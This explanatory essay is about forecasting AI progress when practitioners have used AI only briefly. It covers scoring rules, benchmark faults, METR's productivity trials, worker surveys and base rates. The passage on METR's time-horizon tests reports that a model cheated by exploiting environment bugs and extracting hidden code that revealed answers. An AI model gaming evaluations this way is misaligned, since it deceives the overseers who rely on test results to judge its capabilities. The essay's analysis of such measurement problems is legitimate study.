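# How to forecast AI progress when professionals have used the technology only briefly

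## What is being forecast, how forecasts are scored, and how short the experience is

Forecasting AI progress means stating what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually as a probability or a range. Firms want such forecasts when they plan hiring, governments when they write rules, and professionals when they decide which skills to keep up. People often ask practitioners for these forecasts. Practitioners, such as accountants or software engineers, use AI systems in their own profession but don't build them or forecast for a living. They know their work far better than the systems, which are new and keep changing.

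### Test scores, real work and economic use

Asked how good AI will be at programming in 2028, one person will answer with a test score, another with the share of real jobs that a system finishes properly, and another with the share of firms that use it. Their forecasts can differ by decades even if they agree about the technology.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems get a score. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard programming benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a written report of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes tests that the model never sees. Benchmark scores are the easiest thing to forecast because there is already a record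 of past scores, but they don't directly measure what most people want to know.

Success on real work is the share of actual assignments that a system completes to a standard an employer or client would accept. These assignments have unwritten requirements, and a person has to judge the result. Few organisations record this share, so a forecaster usually has no past figures to use.

How widely AI is used in the economy depends on price, law, habit and trust as well as on ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, distinguishes capability, deployment and societal change, and cites a survey of AI researchers that shows why. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by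 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, although a casual reader would take the two questions for the same one.

### Four sources of a forecast

An experience-based judgement is a forecast that a person makes from their own use of AI systems, without an explicit model or data series. For example, a translator who has watched machine drafts improve for a year might predict that their work will consist only of proofreading in two years. Such a judgement can draw on details that no dataset records, but it depends on what that person happened to try.

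A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, teaching material from a French AI-safety centre, recommends taking three to five similar cases and using their average as a starting point. It is hard to decide which cases are similar to AI; CeSIA's candidates include nuclear technology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A simpler baseline is the no-change forecast, which assumes that a quantity will stay at its present value. Forecasters use it as a minimum standard, since a method that is no more accurate adds nothing.

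Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to a future date. CeSIA's example is the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010. Two more years on the same curve would multiply it by roughly 18. Physical or economic limits will end that growth at some point, but a forecaster can't tell when from the curve alone.

Structured elicitation collects experts' probabilities by a fixed procedure and combines them by a stated rule, such as taking the median. The experts may be AI researchers, practitioners or superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. The results depend a good deal on who takes part. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that his forecasting group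 expected relatively large changes from AI, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a similar exercise expected less.

### How short the experience is

Most professionals first used these systems after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so as of October 2026 they have a little under four years of experience at most. Coding agents, which edit files, run code and carry out tasks with many steps by themselves, came into wide use only in 2025. Even an engineer who adopted them immediately has used them for less than two years.

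Experience with any one model is much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index and has counted how long each model led it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

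The count somewhat overstates the churn because Epoch treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost the top place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against 150.0, a difference far inside the margin of error. Epoch says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads. Practitioners also don't have to switch whenever the leader changes, and many use whatever their employer has bought. Still, the top score rose by almost 11 points between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so an opinion formed in the autumn was about clearly weaker systems than those available by the spring.

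It helps to distinguish years in a profession, months with AI tools, and weeks with the current model. An engineer might have fifteen years in her job, eighteen months with coding agents and five weeks with her current model, and say that in her experience AI can't handle the company's billing code. Her fifteen years are good evidence about why billing code is hard. From the eighteen months, she knows how the tools tend to fail and how fast some of those failures went away. Only the five weeks are evidence about what the current model can do, and if she last tried AI on billing code with the previous model, she has no direct evidence about whether the current one can handle it. Anyone using her forecast should ask which of these periods it is based on.

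### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. Resolution is when a stated source settles the question under stated rules. The outcome then counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast like "AI will probably do this soon" can never turn out wrong, so nobody can learn from it.

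The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability for question i and oᵢ its outcome. Suppose a team lead makes three forecasts about the coming year.

| Question | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model by June | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
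| That model passes the team's own acceptance test | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Half the department uses it weekly by December | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.137. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Nearly all of the team lead's penalty comes from the middle question, even though 0.6 was not a confident forecast.

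Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by rounding up to certainty. However, Sempere points out that forecasters who compete on such scores also have a reason to keep useful information to themselves.

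Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can have it without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. Suppose three of ten questions resolve yes. A forecaster who gives 0.3 for every question is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't indicate which three to expect. Another forecaster gives 0.8 for the three that happen and 0.1 for the seven that don't. Her calibration is slightly off because she was too cautious at both ends, but her forecasts are much more useful and her Brier score is better, at 0.019.

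Scores mean little until many questions have resolved, and few have because the systems are so new. A score based on three questions is almost no evidence of the team lead's forecasting skill. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Someone who makes a forecast about 2035 gets no feedback on it until then.

Rare events make this worse. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to arrive, and until then the person who says 2% has a poorer record than the person who says 0%. Even over 50 years that include one catastrophe, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0196, only slightly better than the second's 0.0200. So a good record for no-change forecasts in quiet years is weak evidence that they will hold up when conditions change suddenly, and forecasters can't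 settle questions about sudden jumps in AI ability by looking at average scores.

### The time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours rather than points. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models a set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models fail more often on longer tasks.

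A 50% horizon of eleven hours refers to the time that a human would need for a task, and the model may finish much sooner, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The model would get half of such tasks wrong, so one couldn't hand them over without checking the results. For work that nobody will check closely, the 80% figure is more relevant, and even 80% is low for many professions.

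### Writing a question that can be settled

The question "Will AI be able to do a junior programmer's job by 2028?" is too vague to settle, because in 2028 two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. A question that can be settled needs a measure, a threshold, a date, a source accepted as final, and a rule for what happens if the test changes.

Finding the measure takes more effort than people expect. Sempere's collaborator Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). "The share of labour that AI has automated" sounds more concrete, but Sempere gives the case of a restaurant owner who designs a new menu and a new kind of service around what machines do well, instead of automating the existing restaurant. It is unclear which old jobs that owner has automated. Even "a leading AI lab" needs a definition.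 Sempere's group settled on any lab that had, within the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time, which only works while someone keeps a record of training runs. Where no single measure captures the idea, he favours asking several overlapping questions and reading the answers together, though this takes more work and makes forecasting rather duller.

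People tend to leave out the rule for what happens if the test changes, because a benchmark looks fixed. The events of 2026 are a good reason to include it.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, original mathematics problems, most of them private. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and revised scores it had already published, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, Epoch warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected set came out on June 12, that share had risen to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. That left 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. According to Digital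 Applied (2026), Epoch considers the original error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks. If so, forecasts that depend on those benchmarks face a similar risk.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on the day of the release that correcting FrontierMath barely changed the ranking of models but raised scores across the board. The correction therefore made little difference to forecasts about rank, but it could change the outcome of a forecast with a threshold. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the old Tier 4. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored 62% on the old set and could have scored 100% on the new one without being any better at mathematics. The answer to "Will a model pass 70% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by July 2026?" can therefore depend on which version is used.

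OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were to blame. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The review found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out. The faulty tasks made up about 16% of the full 500, so a model that solved only the sound ones would have scored about 84%. A forecaster who saw scores level off below 84% could have mistaken the effect of faulty tasks for a slowdown in AI programming.

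Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human fix or specific wording from the problem statement, a sign that it had seen them in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, no one can say what the resulting scores mean.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation four and a half months later, on July 8 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, at least ten points of the 80.3 came from broken tasks, because only about 70% of the tasks are sound. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped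 the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. OpenAI's explanation for the faults applies well beyond programming. Developers wrote the problem reports behind the tasks for one another and sorted out the details in long exchanges, so the written description, the final code and the tests often don't match.

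SWE-bench Verified scores are still available. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is labeled "Flawed", covers 484 of the 500 tasks, and notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A question that names only the benchmark therefore leaves open whose score counts, on how many tasks, and with which scaffold. Such problems are not unusual. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models bunch near the top score, within one to three years. Anyone writing a question that resolves in three years should assume that the benchmark won't stay useful that long.

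Even when a test stays the same, its score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving the attempts out raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

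METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. A question asking whether the model's horizon would exceed 24 hours would have resolved no under the standard rule and yes under either of the others.

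A usable question might be: "By December 31, 2027, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a model on public sale, as a point estimate that counts cheating attempts as failures? If METR has replaced its set of tasks, the answer depends on the figure from the new set." The question still needs a rule for what happens if METR publishes nothing or calls its own number unreliable. Declaring the question void would tend to exclude cases of fast progress and keep cases of slow progress, because tests are most likely to break down when models outgrow them. Forecasters who expected little progress would then look better than they deserve. Naming a second measure or a small panel of judges in advance takes more work but avoids this problem.

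Practitioners can also write questions about their own work and settle them themselves, such as "Of the first 40 bug reports that reach the team in March 2027, will the coding agent then in use fix at least 30, with changes that the usual reviewer accepts without edits?" This question specifies the measure, threshold, date and source. The reviewer might become more lenient before then, so having a second person check a few of the decisions would help. Leaked answers are less of a concern, because nobody can train a model on bug reports that don't exist yet.

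## Deciding how much a practitioner's own experience is worth

A practitioner who has used AI at work for a year or two usually has firm opinions about it, and how much to trust each opinion depends on its subject. An accountant may know exactly where the current model makes mistakes on reconciliations, but misjudge how many hours it saves her and be no better than anyone else at predicting what the models of 2028 will do.

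### When intuition deserves trust

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when to trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgements go wrong. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

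Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern the expert remembers from earlier cases, and that memory supplies the answer. This requires valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have learned those cues through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. A nurse on a neonatal ward who spots an infection before the blood test does meets both conditions. A stock picker fails the first, because any public cue that predicted a share price would already be reflected in the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class as stock picking.

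Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt each time that he had got to know the person. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he had insight into the candidates. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so a few weak, repetitive pieces of evidence can make someone very confident. A practitioner's certainty is therefore no reason to give her forecast more weight.

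Skill in one task may not carry over to another, even within one profession. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may do much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Experts and the people listening to them have trouble telling where the skill ends. For example, a lawyer who is an authority on contracts will also sound like an authority when she talks about the future of language models.

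James Shanteau found in a review that experts tend to do better when the thing they judge stays the same. AI models change quickly, which makes judgements about them harder than equivalent judgements about contracts or fires.

### What the current model does on a person's own tasks

Practitioners' experience is worth most when they get feedback on a model's work quickly and many times a day, and have years of relevant skill to judge it. A programmer who asks a model for a change can run the tests within minutes, and a translator can see at once that a sentence is wrong.

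Mistakes take longer to discover in some professions. A flaw in a contract clause may not surface until a dispute three years later, and nobody may ever notice that a plausible summary of a medical history is wrong. In such work, a practitioner's report that the model "does fine" may only mean that nobody has found the mistakes yet.

Small samples are another problem. Suppose an engineer tries the current model on five billing bugs and it fails on all of them. She'll probably conclude that it can't do billing code. But a model that fixes 45% of such bugs would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so her experience is consistent with any success rate up to about 45%. Ten straight failures would lower that limit to 26%. Practitioners rarely try the same kind of task ten times with a model that has already failed at it, and they rarely retry the task when the next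 model comes out.

Giving up like this can make a wrong belief permanent. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. His example is an early-20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His hunches came true because he was spreading the disease. Similarly, the engineer stops giving billing code to AI, so she never sees it succeed, and her opinion from two models ago still seems to fit everything she has observed.

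### How much the tools help

Practitioners get plenty of feedback on whether their work is finished, but almost none on how much time AI saved them. To judge that, they would have to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and hardly anyone does a task both ways.

The best evidence of how misleading a practitioner's own experience can be comes from METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial with 16 experienced programmers, run between February and June 2025. The developers worked on open-source projects to which they had made an average of 1,500 code contributions over five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

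Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. This order prevented anyone from redefining a task after learning which group it was in. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took about two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

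The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts for forecasts, gave them details of the study's design, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy, but the experts were further off than the developers.

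| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | What a one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

Doing the work themselves moved the developers' estimate by only four points. Yet their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Their expertise was fractionated even within the same work, in that they could tell a long task from a short one but were wrong about how AI would affect either.

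The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed nearly the same slowdown on the tasks where both were available. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they may have been getting something other than speed from it. They may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier, although the trial can't confirm this.

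Becker and colleagues rightly warn against treating the 19% slowdown as a general fact about AI and programming, and they found some evidence that it was worse on the tasks developers knew best. A programmer starting a small project in an unfamiliar language is in a very different position. I think the measurement problem does generalise, because few professions have a better way to tell how long the work would have taken without AI.

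 The developers' reports of where AI helped also held up better than their estimates of how much.

One objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Nearly all of them (93%) had used language models before, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training, and Becker and colleagues used data on hours of use to check part of the objection. Developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

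The trial has little data on developers with more than 50 hours of experience. At first only one developer seemed to have that much, and he was about 25% faster with AI, which encouraged the view that the others just needed more practice. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his hours and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including him reduces the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a quick learning effect but almost no evidence about a slow one. Fifty hours is little more than a working week, and far less practice than the fire commanders had.

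### The 2026 follow-ups

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. METR (2026), published in February, reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

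Some accounts get the direction of the follow-up result wrong, partly because METR writes it as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate essentially unchanged, but the estimate had moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimate. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more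 people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Even with these problems, the follow-up suggests that evidence about AI can go out of date within months. Someone who read in the summer of 2025 that AI slowed experienced developers down would probably have been wrong to repeat it by the end of the year. The developers' original forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% was badly wrong when they made it, but it was close to METR's later estimate for the ten who returned. That may well be luck, but it shows that a forecast that is wrong about current tools can look accurate a year later.

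Self-reported gains have grown much faster than measured ones. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of the work, since people may use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as a dashboard that makes little difference to the project. The median answers to three versions of that question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

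Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. The returning developers' 18% less time means working 1.2 times as fast, and even the favourable end of their interval is only 1.6 times. The two groups differ and the experiment missed tasks where AI helps most, so the gap doesn't measure exaggeration alone. There are other reasons to doubt the reported gains, though. METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned to correct for the bias, or may be overcorrecting.

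### Evidence from other professions

Most professions have nothing like METR's trial of programmers. The next best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link large surveys to official records of pay and hours.

For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers, to take part in a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. The main analysis uses answers from about 18,000 of them. The average worker estimated that ChatGPT could halve working time on about a third of the tasks in their job. If those tasks take an average amount of time, this would save about a sixth of the working week.

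In a follow-up, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 covering 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and put the average time saving at 3%. This doesn't contradict the 17%, which describes what ChatGPT could do if people used it wherever it helps, because many didn't use it or weren't allowed to. But someone who had used the 17% to forecast the average saving would have been too high by a factor of more than five.

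A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* finds no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in Danish records, even for workers who reported large gains, and rules out effects larger than 2% after two years. Those workers may still have been right about their gains, because an employee who finishes a report early may start another one with no change in pay or hours. But self-reported gains are a weak basis for forecasting changes that would appear in such records.

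The Danish workers did better at saying which tasks AI suits. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the workers' answers with GPT-generated ratings that the researchers had checked, and the rankings agreed for 78% of tasks. This agreement doesn't prove that the workers were accurate, but it fits METR's trial, where developers ranked tasks much better than they judged AI's effect on them.

### What models will do in two years

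Two-year forecasts fail the feedback condition because their results arrive too slowly. Someone who started making them when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 has seen one full two-year period end and will soon see the end of a second, which is too few to learn a skill from. The cues are also poor, because a practitioner sees the models that companies have released, but what comes next depends on research, computing power and money that she can't observe.

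Respondents to METR's survey had, on average, 12 years of programming experience and seven months with coding agents. The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. The increase they expected over the next year was smaller than the one they remembered from the previous year. METR hopes to survey the same people again and could then compare this forecast with their later answers. But those answers would also be self-reports, so a match wouldn't show how much AI had helped.

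In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and asked what share of the core work in four tax occupations machines could do. The advisers' estimates were lower than the ratings of the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Advisers who saw these figures raised their estimates, especially for the junior jobs, but didn't change their hiring plans.

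Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers systematically underestimate automation, but their comparison doesn't show that the employers' forecasts were wrong. The official ratings measure the share of core tasks that a computer could in principle perform with current technology, weighting each task equally. They don't predict what will happen. Tax clerks score 100%, yet German tax firms have had trouble finding enough of them for years. The paper also describes the question in two ways, as the share of tasks that machines could take over within the next decade and as the share they could do as of 2024. A tax adviser who thinks that clerks will still have plenty to do in ten years may be right.

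### When the forecaster knows AI but not the job

Expertise in AI doesn't solve the problem. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Almost ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

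He had good reason to expect rapid progress in image analysis, but he lacked a working knowledge of radiology. Any radiologist could have told him in ten minutes that the job also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, comparing it with earlier ones, discussing findings with other doctors and carrying out procedures. Many AI researchers who answer surveys about automation likewise know the technology much better than the work.

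Radiologists' judgement of AI isn't reliable either. Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, which found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew from the same case. So a radiologist who can describe the job well may still misjudge how much a given tool should change it.

### What to ask practitioners for

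It is better to ask a practitioner about her job and use other methods to estimate when AI will be able to do it. Asking her for the date leaves most of what she knows unused.

A good start is to list the tasks in an ordinary week, with rough hours for each, including the meetings, checks and phone calls that job descriptions often leave out. A forecast about "radiology" or "tax advice" then becomes several forecasts about separate tasks, some of which may already have come true.

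Failure cases come next, recorded with the date, the exact model, what the practitioner asked for, what went wrong and how many times she tried. The files should be complete enough for somebody to rerun the tasks on the next model. A forecaster learns more from twenty saved failures, rerun after every major release, than from any number of remembered ones. Rerunning them also counters the habit of never retrying a task that AI once failed. A collection of only failures would make AI look worse than it is, so the collection should also include some ordinary tasks picked at random.

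Practitioners are also the best source on context the model lacks. One developer in METR's trial kept a line of code because of an odd case of backward compatibility, and explained that "the model doesn't know the data". A forecaster can then ask whether a better model would solve the problem or whether someone would first have to write the information down. The answer makes a large difference to the forecast date, because better models arrive every few months, while an undocumented habit can persist in an office for decades.

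A practitioner who does offer a forecast can test it with a premortem, an exercise that Klein developed for project plans and that he and Kahneman recommend. Adapted to forecasts, the exercise has her imagine that the date has come and she was badly wrong, then spend two minutes writing down why. People find more objections when they treat the failure as certain than when someone asks whether they might be mistaken.

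To measure time savings, a practitioner can copy METR's design on a small scale by listing tasks, estimating how long each will take, and flipping a coin to decide which to do without AI. The result won't be very precise. METR's interval ran from 2% to 39% with 246 tasks, and an interval from 30 tasks would be nearly three times as wide if the times varied as much. Thirty tasks would be enough to test a claim of working three times as fast, but not a claim of saving 10%.

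Finally, practitioners should log their predictions and score them. Each prediction needs a probability, a date and a way to settle it, like the question about 40 bug reports above. Predictions that resolve within weeks are best because they give practitioners the feedback they have been missing.

It takes a fair number of them to show skill. Suppose a practitioner claims to be right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of predictions needed is

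n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

which rounds up to 37. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, under which a pure guesser passes at most 5% of the time, and the 0.842 from 80% power, meaning that someone who really is right 70% of the time passes in four cases out of five. In practice she would need at least 24 correct out of 37. Someone who is right 80% of the time needs only about 15 predictions to show it, while a 60% hit rate takes about 153.

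The 37 predictions have to be independent. Ten predictions that all depend on whether the next model can handle long documents count for little more than one. At one independent prediction a week, the test would take more than eight months. If the leading model keeps changing as often as it has since 2024, her predictions would be about several different models.

If 70% of the events on her list don't happen, she can score 70% by answering no every time, so it is fairer to compare her with a no-change forecast on the same list than with the 50% standard. A good record on questions about next month is also evidence of skill only at that range. Collecting 37 independent results for forecasts two years out would take most of a career.

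## Starting from base rates

When nobody's intuition about when an AI advance will happen deserves much trust, a forecaster can still count how often comparable events have happened. This requires no experience with AI, which helps when everyone has used the technology only briefly. But the forecaster must decide which events are comparable, and most of the difficulties come from that decision.

### How to build a base rate

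Suppose an accounting team asks in October 2026 whether, by December 2027, it can let an AI system reconcile bank accounts without anyone checking each line. The forecaster starts by choosing a few reference classes. She might use tasks from the team's own files that a model once failed, accounting products whose makers promised they would make manual checks unnecessary, and tasks that other departments have tried to hand over to AI. Then she counts how many in each class succeeded within fourteen months. If the counts are 2 of 8, 1 of 10 and 4 of 10, her base rates are 25%, 10% and 40%.

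Next she adjusts for specific differences between the team and the reference class. If the team's auditor insists on a human signature for every reconciliation, she should lower her estimate and write down by how much. She should also report the range, such as "about 25%, but anywhere from 10% to 40% depending on the comparison," so readers know that the choice of reference class affects the estimate more than counting more cases would.

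Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky recommended this kind of correction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They argued that people planning a project think about its particular features and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called these the inside view and the outside view, and illustrated them with a failure of his own. He was on a team that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had also guessed about two years, even though he already knew this, and the team ended up taking eight.

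Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a standard procedure called reference class forecasting. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. On average, railways cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Someone planning a railway can use the whole spread of past overruns to decide how much to add to the estimate. British guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write in 2004 recommended adding 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

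These figures are strong evidence that planners' estimates tend to be too low, but weaker evidence that a corrected estimate will be accurate for a particular project, which planners can check only once the project is finished. Transport planners also have an easier job than AI forecasters because they can draw on hundreds of completed projects, and a railway from 1990 has a lot in common with one from 2005.

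### When it has never happened

Some of the most important questions are about events with no past cases. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't exist yet, its historical frequency is 0%, but that doesn't make it impossible.

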